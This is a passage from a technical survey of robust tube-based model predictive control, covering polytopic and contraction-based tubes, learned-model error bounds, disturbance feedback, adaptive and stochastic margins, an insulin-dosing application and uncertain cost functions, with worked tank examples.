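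Both designs normally rely on a gain K that works for every model, which can be hard to find. Villanueva, Müller and Houska (2022), in *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC*, avoid it by choosing an action for each corner of the cross-section. They write the cross-section as {x : Fx ≤ y}, where the rows of F are the directions of the faces and y contains their positions. Corner j is then at Vⱼy for a fixed matrix Vⱼ. If uⱼ is the action at that corner, the next cross-section y⁺ has to satisfy

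F(AᵢVⱼy + Bᵢuⱼ) + d ≤ y⁺

for every vertex model i and every corner j, where d holds the furthest that a disturbance can push the state in each face's direction.

Checking the corners is enough because every state inside is a weighted average of them. The controller applies the same weighted average of the corner actions, so the next state is the same weighted average of points in the next cross-section and therefore lies there too. Villanueva and colleagues prove that the condition is also necessary. If any control law, even a discontinuous one, leads from one cross-section into the next, some set of corner actions satisfies the inequality.

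The formula Vⱼy holds only while the same faces meet at the same corners. For example, cutting a corner off a square produces a pentagon with a short fifth side. If that side moves outwards past the old corner, it no longer touches the shape, and the formula gives two points outside the shape instead of corners. Adding the linear inequalities Ey ≤ 0 rules this out and keeps the problem convex.

Villanueva and colleagues count one design as never more conservative than another only if it can represent all of the other's tubes and control laws. By this standard, and under assumptions that make the designs comparable, their design is never more conservative than rigid or homothetic tubes, or than elastic tubes in systems with two states. In higher dimensions, their design does not meet this standard against elastic tubes, and only numerical examples favour it. Part of the design's advantage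 comes from its control law. In the plane, three corner actions determine an affine law (a linear rule plus a constant), so a hexagon with six free corner actions can represent laws that no single K can.

These designs require more computation. In *Efficient Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC via Variables Restriction and Template Selection*, Badalamenti, Mulagaleti and colleagues count the variables and inequalities in their versions of the homothetic and configuration-constrained designs. For a problem with two states, one action, hexagonal cross-sections, four vertex models, six limits and a horizon of ten steps, the homothetic tube needs 44 variables and 341 inequalities, and the configuration-constrained tube needs 132 variables and up to 2,046 inequalities.

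Both counts grow only linearly with the horizon. The number of corners is the bigger problem, since for a system with ten states a box has 20 faces but 1,024 corners. Badalamenti and colleagues therefore start from a simplex, the generalisation of a triangle, which has only 11 corners in ten dimensions. Their algorithm cuts off one corner at a time, choosing the cut that most improves the region the controller can hold. They also describe compromises, such as a homothetic tube with free corner actions. There is still no general method for choosing the best set of faces, and Badalamenti, Borja-Conde and colleagues (2025) call this choice an active area of research in *Configuration-Constrained Tube MPC for Periodic Operation*.

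Ellipsoids have no corners. In *Scalable tube model predictive control of uncertain linear systems using ellipsoidal sets*, Parsi, Iannelli and Smith (2022) move and scale one ellipsoid of fixed shape, and the size of their online problem grows linearly with the number of states. They acknowledge that fixing the shape can make the tube grow faster. This may still be the better choice for a large system, because a less conservative tube is useless if the computer can't finish before the next sampling time.

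### Nonlinear systems

A polytope of linear models can also cover a nonlinear system. For angles up to 1 radian, sin x always equals cx for some c between 0.84 and 1, so a pendulum model with an uncertain c includes the true pendulum. This is safe but conservative, because the tube allows for every c in that range even though the angle determines c exactly.

The alternative is to find a nonlinear replacement for A + BK. In the linear case, this matrix tells engineers how fast the real state approaches the planned one, and the answer is the same everywhere. For a nonlinear system, Köhler, Soloperto and colleagues (2019), in *A computationally efficient robust model predictive control framework for uncertain nonlinear systems*, assume that there is a feedback law κ(x, z, v) and an incremental Lyapunov function V(x, z, v). (This V is not the optimal cost from the earlier sections.) It measures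 the squared distance between the real state x and the planned state z, and it shrinks whenever both follow the nominal model:

V(x⁺, z⁺, v⁺) ≤ ρ²V(x, z, v), with ρ < 1.

For the tank, V = (x − z)² and ρ = 0.5. In general, V must lie between two positive multiples of the squared distance between the states, so the states are close when V is small.

The tube then needs only one number per step. Let s be a bound on the square root of V. It follows

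s⁺ = ρs + w(z, v, s), with s = 0 at the measured state,

where w bounds the model error at every point within distance s of the plan. In the tank, the error at such a point is at most 0.1(|z| + s), which gives s⁺ = 0.5s + 0.1(|z| + s), the same recursion as before. Each limit g(x, u) ≤ 0 becomes g(z, v) + cs ≤ 0, where the constant c says how quickly the limit can tighten as the state moves away from the plan. For the tank's level c is 1, and for the pump it is 0.5, because half of any error goes into the correction.

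Recursive feasibility also requires that the error bound w for a neighbourhood not exceed the bound for any larger neighbourhood containing it. When the controller replans, the new plan starts from a different point, and its smaller tube must fit inside the old one. The tank's formula satisfies this condition because moving the centre by some distance raises |z| by at most that distance, and the smaller s offsets this increase.

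This adds one state and one action to the ordinary planning problem. For a system with ten states and three actions, a method that plans a full ellipsoid and gain at each step would add 55 states and 30 actions. Köhler and colleagues describe their method as simpler but more conservative. While the plant runs, the controller uses only constants derived from V and κ, without evaluating either one. It also avoids regions where w exceeds a preset cap, even if the state constraints allow them.

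Earlier methods without feedback used a Lipschitz constant instead of ρ. This constant is the largest factor by which one step of the model can multiply the distance between two states. It is 2 for the system that doubles its deviation, so the tube at least doubles at every step.

#### Finding a contraction rate

Engineers still have to find V and κ. Contraction metrics reduce this to a condition on very small errors. At each state x, a positive definite matrix M(x) defines the length of a small displacement, and a gain K(x) says how the controller reacts to it. Let G(x, u) = ∂f/∂x + (∂f/∂u)K(x) be the local version of A + BK. The condition is

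GᵀM(x⁺)G ≤ ρ²M(x)

at all permitted states and actions, where the inequality between matrices means that the difference has no negative eigenvalue. Now draw the shortest path from z to x, measured with M. The controller adds up the reactions K(x)dx along the path and applies the total. One step later every small piece of the path is shorter by at least the factor ρ, and so is the whole path.

A system with one state shows what this gains:

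x⁺ = x + 0.1x³ + u.

With the fixed gain K = −0.5, the local rate is 0.5 + 0.3x², which rises to 0.8 at the limits. A disturbance of up to 0.1 then calls for a tube of radius 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5. With K(x) = −0.5 − 0.3x², the rate is 0.5 everywhere. Adding up along the path gives the control law

u = v − 0.5(x − z) − 0.1(x³ − z³),

the error follows e⁺ = 0.5e + w exactly, and the radius is 0.2. The stronger corrections use more of the actuator's range, so the gain in permitted states isn't free.

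With more states, M and K are usually polynomials, and a computer searches for their coefficients by semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. *Dynamic Constraint Tightening for Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Racing via Contraction Analysis* (2026) does this for a racing car with bounded errors in tyre parameters and bounded outside forces. The resulting homothetic tube prevented constraint violations on a demanding racing line while the car drove at and beyond its handling limits.

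### Error bounds for learned models

When the equations of a system are unknown, engineers can fit a model to data. One option is a Koopman model, which replaces the state with a longer list of functions of the state, chosen so that the list evolves almost linearly. For a pendulum with angle x₁ and speed x₂, the list could be Φ(x) = (x₁, x₂, sin x₁). A bilinear Koopman model also allows products of the action with the entries of the list. Least squares gives the coefficients, but constructing a tube also requires a bound on the remaining error.

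Higuchi and Sato (2026), in *Contraction-Based Model Predictive Control using Bilinear Koopman Realizations with Proportional Error Bounds*, use a bound of the form

‖error‖ ≤ c₁‖Φ(x)‖ + c₂‖u‖.

Like the parameter error in the tank, it vanishes at the target. Its constants have two parts. One comes from finitely many samples and a finite sampling interval, and shrinks with more data and faster sampling. The other comes from the choice of functions, because a short list of them can't represent every system exactly. More data doesn't remove this second part, and the theorem assumes that someone can bound it.

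Predicting several steps ahead raises another problem, because after one step the third entry of the predicted list may no longer be the sine of the first. Such a list doesn't correspond to any state of the pendulum, and the error bound doesn't apply to it. So Higuchi and Sato keep only the predicted angle and speed, and recompute the sine before the next step.

The tube radius then follows

s⁺ = ρs + a(c₁‖Φ(z)‖ + c₂‖v‖),

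where a converts ordinary distance into distance under the metric. This has the same form as the tank's 0.6s + 0.1|z|, and ρ already allows for every model error within the bound, as 0.6 did. They also add a cost for large radii, so the optimiser prefers plans on which the model is accurate. If the error bound holds, the state converges exponentially to the target. *Tube MPC for Bilinear Koopman Models using Robust Control Contraction Metrics* (2026) instead assumes that the error lies in a fixed set, which doesn't shrink near the target.

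Higuchi and Sato tested their controller on a simulated pendulum, with 10,000 samples for each of two constant actions and c₁ = c₂ = 0.0003. A constant bound must cover the worst permitted state and action, so it is about 0.0068, mostly because of the action limit of 20. The proportional bound is about 0.0018 at the starting state with an action of 5. Their method achieved the lowest total cost of the four they compared. A competing tube method with a constant bound was so conservative that it used only small actions.

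The evidence is limited to one starting state, and Higuchi and Sato took the two constants from earlier work instead of deriving them from these samples. Their optimisation was also the slowest. When it took longer than the 0.01 seconds available, the controller used the shifted old plan, which preserves the guarantee.

With probability 1 − β over the training data, this bound holds for all permitted states and actions at once. It can be false for an unlucky data set, but otherwise it holds for the whole run.

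A few months earlier the same two researchers used a weaker kind of guarantee in *Bilinear Koopman-Based Robust Model Predictive Control for Unknown Nonlinear Systems* (2026). They chose a fixed error set, drew fresh test samples and counted how many errors fell inside. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency can stray from the true one, turns this count into a guaranteed coverage. Suppose all of 10,000 test errors fall inside. At 99% confidence, the inequality guarantees that at least 98.4% of future errors will too. Over 400 steps, that still permits six or seven errors outside the set on average, and the tube proof allows none. (A sharper test for the case of no misses would guarantee about 99.95%.)

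The test samples are also drawn independently from a chosen distribution, whereas the controller determines which states the system visits. Higuchi and Sato acknowledge that the guarantee covers the validation data but not the trajectory the system follows under control, and say that many Koopman-based methods share this weakness.

### Where the guarantee breaks

Most tube methods for uncertain parameters need one feedback law K that works for the whole polytope, and stabilising each vertex separately is not enough. Suppose one vertex model, with feedback, sends the state (p, q) to (2q, 0) and another sends it to (0, 2p). Each alone brings every state to zero in two steps. Their average sends (p, q) to (q, p), which never shrinks the state, and a system that alternates between them can quadruple the state every two steps. Engineers therefore look for a single set or a single distance that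 shrinks under all vertices.

Sometimes no single gain stabilises every possible model. In the system x⁺ = 1.5x + bu, with b anywhere between 0.5 and 3, each value of b has its own range of stabilising gains. For b = 0.5 the gain has to lie between −5 and −1, and for b = 3 between −0.83 and −0.17, so no gain works for both. Corner actions don't help here either. If b can change at every step, no rule based only on the current state keeps the system within a bounded interval. If b is constant, the controller has to learn it from data.

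Dey and Bhasin want to drop the common gain by designing K for the current estimate and treating the remaining parameter error as a disturbance. But they assume a terminal set that K keeps invariant against this disturbance. For any state x in that set and any model in the polytope, (A + BK)x equals (Â + B̂K)x plus one of the allowed disturbances, so it stays in the set. K is therefore still a common gain that works for every model, although the usual quadratic test might not detect this.

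**The tube outgrows the limits.** Doubling an outside disturbance doubles the tube. Doubling a parameter error does more, because old errors also die out more slowly. For the tank with K = −0.5:

| Bound on δ | Contraction rate | Margin at z = 0.2 | Highest level the plan can hold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.133 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
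| 0.5 | 1.0 | No finite margin | 0 |

In nonlinear systems the contraction rate may hold only near the plan, so Köhler and colleagues also cap the tube's radius. If the tube is too large, the planning problem has no solution, so the failure is at least visible before the controller acts.

**The bound on the model error can be wrong** because the error is larger than assumed or of a different kind. Delays and dynamics that the model leaves out make the error depend on past states and actions, so a bound based only on the current ones can fail. *Model predictive control for linear uncertain systems using integral quadratic constraints* (Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues, 2021) handles this for linear systems by making the tube size depend on earlier states and actions. It sets the size from the state of a stable scalar equation that tracks how strongly the plan has excited the unmodelled part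 of the system.

A bound that is too small leaves the planning problem solvable, and the optimiser may steer towards states where the model's errors lower a plan's predicted cost. Suppose the tank's engineers assume |δ| ≤ 0.1, the true δ is 0.2, and the plan holds the level at 0.8, the highest level their margin allows. After one step the level is 0.96, still inside the tube and below the limit. The model error in that step was 0.16, twice what the bound allows at this level, so a controller that checks its predictions could detect the mistake. If the plan stays at 0.8, the next level is 1.07 and the tank overflows.

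## Reducing the price of the margin

A tube can be larger than necessary. The fixed gain K may correct errors poorly, the bound on the disturbance may include cases that later measurements rule out, and the guarantee covers sequences of disturbances that almost never happen. Engineers can shrink the tube with better feedback, with learning, or by accepting a small probability of violating a constraint. These methods need more computing time or stronger assumptions about the disturbance.

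### The plan that tubes approximate

The ideal plan fixes only the first action. Each later step has its own rule that gives an action for every possible state, instead of using the fixed gain K. The optimiser chooses these rules to minimise the worst-case cost while keeping within the limits under every allowed sequence of disturbances. Control theorists call this min-max feedback MPC.

The tank shows what the rules are worth. Suppose the level starts in the middle and should be as close to the middle as possible two steps later. If the optimiser has to fix both actions now, the best it can do is leave the pump off, and the worst final level is 0.2. With a rule, the pump can remove the first disturbance after measuring it, which leaves only the second, 0.1. After N steps the worst deviation is 0.1N for fixed actions and still 0.1 for the rule. The difference lies in the order of the choices:

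- fixed actions: min over u(0), u(1), then max over w(0), w(1);
- rules: min over u(0), max over w(0), min over u(1), max over w(1).

Planning a fixed sequence of actions doesn't account for later replanning, so it rules out states that the controller could handle. In the system whose deviation doubles, it rules out every state once the horizon reaches four steps.

A rule for every possible state contains infinitely many numbers. If the system is linear and the limits and the cost are convex, the planner only has to consider the extreme disturbances, but the plan needs a separate action for each history of extremes. A ten-step plan needs 1,023 actions for the tank and 349,525 for a system with two independent disturbances. *Relationships Between Affine Feedback Policies for Robust Control with Constraints* (Goulart and Kerrigan, 2005) describes the exact solutions available at the time as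 exponentially complex or intractable for use while the plant runs.

### Affine disturbance feedback

A natural compromise is to allow only affine rules, in which each action is a constant plus a linear function of the states measured so far. Goulart and Kerrigan show that even this search is awkward. Their example is x⁺ = x + u + w, starting at zero, with |u| ≤ 3, |w| ≤ 1 and three steps. The first action is zero, the second is L₁x(1) and the third is L₂x(2). The actions stay within their limit exactly when

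|L₁| ≤ 3 and |L₂| · (|1 + L₁| + 1) ≤ 3.

The pairs (L₁, L₂) = (−1, 3) and (1, 1) both pass, but their average, (0, 2), gives 4 and fails. The set of permitted gains is therefore not convex, and standard solvers can't search it reliably.

The trouble comes from the product of the two gains. L₂ multiplies x(2), which already depends on L₁. Affine disturbance feedback avoids the product by reacting to past disturbances:

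u(i) = v(i) + M(i,0)w(0) + … + M(i,i−1)w(i−1).

The controller can do this because it can calculate each disturbance one step after it occurs. In the example, the second action becomes M₁w(0) and the third M₂w(0) + M₃w(1), and the limits become |M₁| ≤ 3 and |M₂| + |M₃| ≤ 3. The two rules that passed correspond to (M₁, M₂, M₃) = (−1, 0, 3) and (1, 2, 1). Their average is now (0, 1, 2), which also passes.

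The set of permitted v and M is always convex. For any one sequence of disturbances, the states and actions are affine functions of v and M, so every limit is a linear inequality in v and M. The permitted set contains the v and M that satisfy these inequalities for every sequence, so it is an intersection of convex sets and therefore convex. If W has flat faces, a single linear program finds a permitted plan.

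Goulart and Kerrigan also prove that every affine rule based on past states has a disturbance rule that produces the same actions, and vice versa. For instance, the averaged rule above is the same as u(2) = 2x(2) − x(1). Fixed actions (M = 0) and a fixed gain K are both special cases, so with the same terminal set this method finds a plan wherever either of them does. It can still do worse than min-max feedback, because an affine rule's adjustment for an inflow of −0.1 must be exactly the opposite of its adjustment for +0.1, even if only one of those inflows threatens a limit.

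The number of matrices M(i,j) is N(N−1)/2, which is 45 for ten steps and 435 for thirty.

### Optimising the feedback together with the plan

System-level synthesis describes a feedback law by its effects. Let Φ(k) be what remains of a disturbance in the state k steps later, and Ψ(k) the action taken against it at that time. Any choice that satisfies

Φ(0) = I, Φ(k+1) = AΦ(k) + BΨ(k)

corresponds to a real controller. These conditions are linear, so the optimiser can choose the responses directly and never has to search over gains.

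For the tank, two possible responses are to remove half of the remaining error at each step, as K = −0.5 does, or to remove all of it at once:

| Response | Largest planned levels | Largest planned actions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Half at each step | 1, 0.9, 0.85, 0.825 | 0.5, 0.45, 0.425, 0.4125 |
| All at once | 1, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4 |

Removing the whole deviation at once is better for a tank that should stay nearly full. A gentler response leaves more of the pump's range available, which helps if the tank has to fill quickly. With an ordinary tube, engineers have to choose between the two responses before the plant starts.

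Sieber, Bennani and Zeilinger (2021), in *A System Level Approach to Tube-based Model Predictive Control*, optimise the response to disturbances at every sampling time. They first prove that choosing a separate response for every disturbance is equivalent to affine disturbance feedback. They then make the response depend on the time since the disturbance but not on the step at which it occurred, so the number of variables grows linearly with the horizon. This restriction alone would also force the plan to follow the same feedback law as the corrections, so they add free variables for the plan.

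They compared the three methods on a system with two state variables, one action and a horizon of ten steps. The disturbance on the second variable was at most 0.1. For each method, they raised θ, the bound on the first variable's disturbance, until the method had no solution from any state. The costs and times are averages over 10,000 random disturbance sequences at θ = 0.05.

| Method | θ at which no plan exists | Mean cost | Mean solve time |
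| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tube with fixed K | 0.13 | 30.44 | 6.9 ms |
| System-level tube | 0.15 | 26.38 | 33.5 ms |
| Full disturbance feedback | 0.16 | 24.61 | 53.2 ms |

The system-level tube achieved about 70% of the cost reduction that full disturbance feedback offers and took 63% as long. It was still almost five times slower than the fixed tube, which already used a gain chosen to make the margins small. These results come from one small example, and the costs were measured from only one starting state, so the ranking is more reliable than the percentages.

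The feedback can also be optimised before the plant starts. In *Computationally efficient robust MPC using optimized constraint tightening*, Parsi, Anagnostaras and colleagues (2022) choose the disturbance feedback that minimises the sum of the squared margins, then run an MPC problem no larger than the ordinary one. On two spring-and-mass systems, the optimisation was about ten times faster than with full disturbance feedback, and it had a solution from more starting states than a fixed-gain tube. In one case, with a horizon of 15 steps, the region of starting states with a solution was at first smaller than the tube's, because minimising the margins does not guarantee a larger region. Requiring every margin to be no larger than the fixed-gain tube's solved this. Where both methods had a solution, their costs differed by at most 0.5%, so the method enlarged the set of permitted states but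 hardly improved performance.

### Learning a smaller bound

A controller with better feedback must still guard against everything the original uncertainty bound allows, but measurements can shrink that bound. Set-membership estimation does this by keeping every parameter value that could have produced the data and discarding the rest.

The tank with an uncertain parameter follows x⁺ = (1 + δ)x + u + w, where |δ| ≤ 0.1 and now |w| ≤ 0.02. If the next level at x = 0.8 is 0.05 higher than x + u, then 0.8δ + w = 0.05. Since the inflow w is between −0.02 and 0.02, 0.8δ lies between 0.03 and 0.07, and δ between 0.0375 and 0.0875. One measurement has cut the interval for δ to a quarter of its width. At x = 0.1, the same inflow would leave an uncertainty of ±0.2 in the estimate of δ, and at x = 0 the measurement gives no information about δ. A controller that keeps the level near the middle, as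 it should, therefore learns δ slowly.

The new interval is always the overlap of the old one and the one from the data, so it can only shrink. The true δ is never discarded if δ is constant and the bound on w is correct, but it can be if the bound is wrong. Suppose the true δ is 0.05 and a single inflow of 0.04 arrives at x = 0.8. The interval becomes 0.075 to 0.1, and no later measurement can restore 0.05. Later data may leave the interval empty, which reveals the fault, but until then the tube is too small or in the wrong place.

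The margin shrinks more if the controller also updates its planning model. For a plan that holds the level at 0.5 with K = −0.5, the original interval needs a margin of 0.175. With the smaller interval and a planning model that still assumes δ = 0, the margin is about 0.155. Moving the planning model to the middle of the smaller interval, δ = 0.0625, reduces it to about 0.079. Most of the reduction therefore comes from updating the model, which is also the change that endangers recursive feasibility.

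Shrinking the parameter set only loosens the limits, so the shifted old plan remains valid. Changing the planning model can invalidate that plan, because it follows the old model's dynamics. Dey and Bhasin (2026), in *Output Feedback MPC with Adaptive Tubes*, handle the two changes separately. They study linear systems in which the controller measures only some states and estimates the rest, so their margin also covers the estimation error.

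Before accepting a new model, their controller looks for a new gain, terminal cost and terminal set. Apart from the usual terminal conditions for the new model, these have to satisfy a compatibility condition:

F_new(x⁺) ≤ F_old(x) − ℓ(x, K_old x),

where x⁺ is the next state under the new model and the new gain. This is the descent condition with a change of model in the middle, and it stops the switch from raising the cost. If the controller finds nothing suitable, it keeps the old model and only shrinks the set. If the condition holds but the new planning problem turns out to have no solution, it goes back to the old model, for which the shifted plan still works.

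Recursive feasibility comes from the fallback, and the compatibility condition protects stability. Both results need the true parameters to be constant and inside the initial set, and every disturbance to stay within its bound. At the start, the limits must also leave room after subtracting the worst estimation error, a robustly invariant terminal set must exist, and the planning problem must have a solution. The theorem doesn't cover how often the controller will accept an update. In the one simulated example, which had two states, the tube shrank over the first few steps, and the controller performed better than without adaptation once it had learned enough.

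### Subtracting a constant bias

Some disturbances persistently act in the same direction. Suppose a leak in a neighbouring pipe adds 0.08 to the tank at every step, on top of random inflows of at most 0.02. The total stays within the old bound of 0.1, so the tube's guarantee holds. But on average the error follows e⁺ = 0.5e + 0.08 and settles at 0.16, so the level stays too high.

Offset-free control treats the constant part as an extra state d, which the model assumes stays the same from one step to the next. After each step the controller compares the measured level with the prediction and moves its estimate d̂ by a fraction of the difference, for example half:

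d̂⁺ = d̂ + 0.5 (measured level − predicted level).

It then subtracts d̂ from the pump's action. The estimation error halves at each step, apart from the effect of the random inflows, which can keep it as large as 0.02. The margin must eventually cover this 0.02 plus the random inflow itself, 0.04 in total. With K = −0.5, the margin must then be 0.08 instead of 0.2.

The controller takes time to reach the smaller margin. If it starts with d̂ = 0 and the only known bound is |d| ≤ 0.08, the margin rises to 0.12 at the second step before falling towards 0.08. The pump must also constantly counteract the leak. With room left for d̂ as large as 0.1 and corrections of up to 0.04, the plan can use actions of only ±0.36, compared with ±0.4 for the original tube.

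This is a conventional method for constant or slowly varying disturbances, as Jimoh (2019) notes in *A Novel Approach to Disturbance Rejection in Constrained Model Predictive Control*. If the bias drifts by up to r per step, the estimate in the example can lag by an additional 2r, which the margin must also cover.

A controller can cancel only the disturbances that its actuator can reach. The controller of the cart whose action changes its speed can counter a constant headwind, but it has no action that cancels an unexpected jump in position. Tao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive MPC in the Presence of Nonlinear Time-Varying Uncertainties*, split the uncertainty into these two parts. An adaptive controller estimates and cancels the reachable part, and a feedback gain reduces the effect of the other part on the states that matter most. They then tighten the limits by a bound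 on the remaining deviation. The uncertainty must be bounded, and the reachable part must not change too abruptly, but the uncertainty may vary with time and state in an unknown way, whereas set-membership methods usually need a known formula with constant parameters.

The bias also has to appear in the prediction errors. Suppose the level sensor always reads 0.1 too low. The measured level changes exactly as the model predicts, so d̂ stays at zero and the tank overflows when the sensor reads 0.9. Someone has to check the sensor against the real level to find the error. An overseer's bias can likewise go unnoticed until someone compares its scores with outcomes.

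### Accepting a small probability of failure

Once the controller has removed the bias, the remaining disturbance may look like random noise. A worst-case tube must still allow for the largest disturbance acting in the same direction at every step. Stochastic tubes instead use a chance constraint, which requires the state to be within its limits with probability at least 1 − ε at each step.

Suppose the tank's inflows are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation 0.033, so the old bound of 0.1 is three standard deviations. Under e⁺ = 0.5e + w, the variance of the error settles at 0.033²/(1 − 0.25), so the error's standard deviation is 0.0385. The error stays within 1.96 standard deviations with probability 95% and within 3.29 with probability 99.9%.

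| What engineers know about the inflow | Margin for 95% | Margin for 99.9% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is Gaussian | 0.075 | 0.127 |
| Only its mean and variance | 0.172 | 1.217 |
| It never exceeds 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

If the inflow is known to be Gaussian, the 99.9% margin is only 0.05 units of level larger than the 95% margin. Otherwise, the 99.9% margin is larger than the tank's entire range of ±1.

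The middle row uses Markov's inequality, which bounds the probability that e² exceeds r by the mean of e² divided by r. Karam, Tacchi-Bénard and Fiacchini (2026) build their tubes this way in *A Stochastic Tube-Based MPC Framework with Hard Input Constraints*. Their disturbances have no upper bound, so the feedback may require more than the actuator can deliver. To handle this, they include the actuator's limit in the error dynamics and assume a system that is stable without control.

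A large disturbance can also push the state to where no valid plan exists. The plan may therefore start from the measured state, from the state the old plan predicted, or from anywhere on the line between them. A valid plan always exists from the predicted state, so the problem stays feasible, but the plan may temporarily not reflect the system's actual state. The probability of meeting the limits is also calculated only at the start, so after a run of bad disturbances the current risk of violating them can be much higher than that probability implies.

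**The probability applies to one step.** At 99.9% per step, a controller that acts every five minutes breaks a limit about once every three and a half days. For a longer period, engineers can use Boole's inequality, by which the probability of at least one failure is no more than the sum of the individual failure probabilities. For 95% over 100 steps, 99.95% per step is therefore enough, which raises the margin in the Gaussian tank only to 0.134. *Stochastic Data-driven Predictive Control of Linear Systems with Sub-Gaussian Disturbances* (2026) points to the same inequality for handling several limits jointly. (Sub-Gaussian means that large values are at least as rare as under some Gaussian.)

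The inflow distribution can have a heavier tail than assumed. If the inflow is zero in 99 steps out of 100 and ±0.333 otherwise, its mean and variance are the same as before. But each shock pushes the error past the 99.9% margin for two steps, so the failure rate is about 2%, twenty times the intended 0.1%. The 95% margin still holds, because the error exceeds it only about 3% of the time. A test at the 95% level would therefore not show that the 99.9% margin is too small.

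A small bias has a similar effect. If the Gaussian inflow has a mean of 0.02, the average error is 0.04 and the failure rate at the 99.9% margin rises to about 1.2%. Karam and colleagues note that their method could include biased or correlated disturbances if engineers can bound the means and covariances. Estimating the bias and subtracting it is better still.

### Insulin dosing

An artificial pancreas combines several of these ideas. It measures blood glucose with a sensor and delivers insulin with a pump, and it should keep glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Low glucose can quickly become life-threatening. Because insulin acts with a delay and the pump can't remove insulin it has already delivered, the controller has to leave a margin above the lower limit when it doses.

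Licini, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A robust tube-based MPC approach for safer insulin dosing*, use a model with five states, from stomach contents to blood glucose. A Kalman filter, which estimates the state from noisy measurements, also estimates a constant disturbance, as in offset-free control. They assume the remaining noise is Gaussian and replace it with boxes that contain it with probability 95% at each step. For the five-dimensional noise on the state, they divide the other 5% equally among the ten faces of the box, which puts each face 2.58 standard deviations from the centre. From these boxes they compute one invariant set for the difference between the true state and the estimate, and another for the difference between the estimate and the plan. The margin on the plan is the sum of these two sets.

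In tests on an FDA-accepted simulator of type 1 diabetes, the controller produced fewer episodes of low glucose than ordinary MPC when patients announced meals wrongly, while using a similar amount of insulin. The comparison supports the margin, but the method lacks the guarantee of a worst-case tube. With a reading every five minutes, about fourteen disturbances a day, or 5%, fall outside the box. Most of them may do no harm, since the invariant sets allow for the worst accumulation of smaller ones. A wrongly announced meal also affects glucose for hours, so independent Gaussian noise describes it poorly, and the constant-disturbance estimate has to absorb much of its effect. The controller may also relax the lower limit to keep the planning problem feasible.

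Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* that a good group average can hide low glucose in vulnerable patients. Errors are larger and more persistent for a patient whose body differs strongly from the model, so a 95% box fitted to typical patients may cover far less than 95% of that patient's disturbances.

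## When the cost function itself is uncertain

A tube guarantees that the real system stays within its limits, but not that the cost will be low. A standard tube controller minimises the cost of the planned path, which the real system almost never follows exactly.

In the tank example, the fixed-size tube keeps the real level within 0.2 of the planned one. The owner wants a level of 0.5. Each unit below that costs 1 and each unit above it costs 3. The plan settles at 0.5, where its predicted cost is zero, but the real level can be anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, so the real cost can reach 0.6. A plan at 0.4 has a predicted cost of 0.1, but its real cost never exceeds 0.3. Both plans meet every limit, so the tube alone is no reason to prefer the one with the lower worst-case cost.

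### Scoring the whole tube

In this example the engineers know the cost function exactly, and the cost is uncertain only because the state is. The remedy is to evaluate the cost at all the states in the tube instead of just at its centre. Most of the work on this is in economic MPC, where the stage cost can measure something like energy use or lost production instead of distance from a target.

*Robust Economic Model Predictive Control without Terminal Conditions* (Schwenkel, Köhler and colleagues, 2019) analyses three stage costs for such a controller. Let ℓ be the real stage cost, S the set of possible errors, and z and v the planned state and action.

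| Score | Formula | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | ℓ(z, v) | Long-run average of the real cost ≤ ℓ(z*, v*) + cr + ε |
| Average over the tube | mean of ℓ(z + e, v + Ke) over all e in S | Average over the possible paths in the tube ≤ score at (z*, v*) + ε |
| Worst case over the tube | maximum of ℓ(z + e, v + Ke) over all e in S | Long-run average of the real cost ≤ score at (z*, v*) + ε |

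Here (z*, v*) is the steady state with the best score, r is the size of the largest error, and c is the fastest rate at which the cost can change with the error. The term ε appears because the controller has no terminal cost or terminal set, and it shrinks as the horizon grows. The guarantees also require that the system can reach the steady state and that, in the nominal model, no other way of operating has a lower long-run cost.

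The worst-case guarantee is at least as strong as the nominal one. For the tank, leaving out ε, the nominal guarantee is 0 + 3 × 0.2 = 0.6 and the worst-case guarantee is 0.3. The average gives every error in the tube equal weight, so it doesn't bound the cost of any particular path. For instance, the leak in the previous section held the error near 0.16, towards one end of the tube.

In the tank, a level of 0.4 is best both on average and in the worst case. The two criteria give different targets in an example that Schwenkel and colleagues simulated. A capital stock x produces 5x^0.34 in each period, of which the controller invests u and the rest is consumed. The next stock is u + w, where w is a random disturbance between −1 and 1. The stage cost is −ln(5x^0.34 − u), so a lower cost means more consumption. The target stocks in the table follow from these formulas, and the costs come from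 2,000 simulated periods.

| Score | Target stock | Highest real cost | Average real cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | 2.23 | −1.143 | −1.445 |
| Average over the tube | 2.43 | −1.168 | −1.447 |
| Worst case over the tube | 3.23 | −1.205 | −1.427 |

Using the worst-case score builds up a larger stock as a reserve. Compared with the nominal score, it raises consumption in the worst period by about 6% and lowers typical consumption by about 2%. The average score does best on average, by a small margin. It has an advantage here because the error is the latest disturbance and really is uniform over the tube. In a system where errors accumulate, some parts of the tube are more likely than others.

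### A price or preference that nobody knows exactly

The cost function can be uncertain because the price of electricity is unknown when the controller plans, or because the owner cannot say how much a deviation matters compared with the energy needed to correct it. Let θ contain the unknown numbers, Θ be the known set of values θ can take, and J(u, θ) be the total cost of plan u.

The tube doesn't depend on θ, so the limits hold whatever θ is, but widening the tube gives no protection against a wrong price. Protection has to come from the objective. One option is to choose the plan whose highest possible cost is lowest:

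minimise over u the maximum over θ in Θ of J(u, θ).

An extra variable t turns this into an ordinary minimisation with constraints:

minimise t over u and t, subject to J(u, θ) ≤ t for every θ in Θ.

The two problems have the same solution. For any plan, the smallest t that satisfies the constraints is the plan's worst-case cost, so minimizing t over all plans selects the one with the lowest worst-case cost. *Automatic Scenario Generation for Robust Optimal Control Problems* (Zagorowska, Falugi and colleagues, 2022) uses this step for nonlinear systems in which the stage cost, the terminal cost and the limits may all depend on uncertain quantities.

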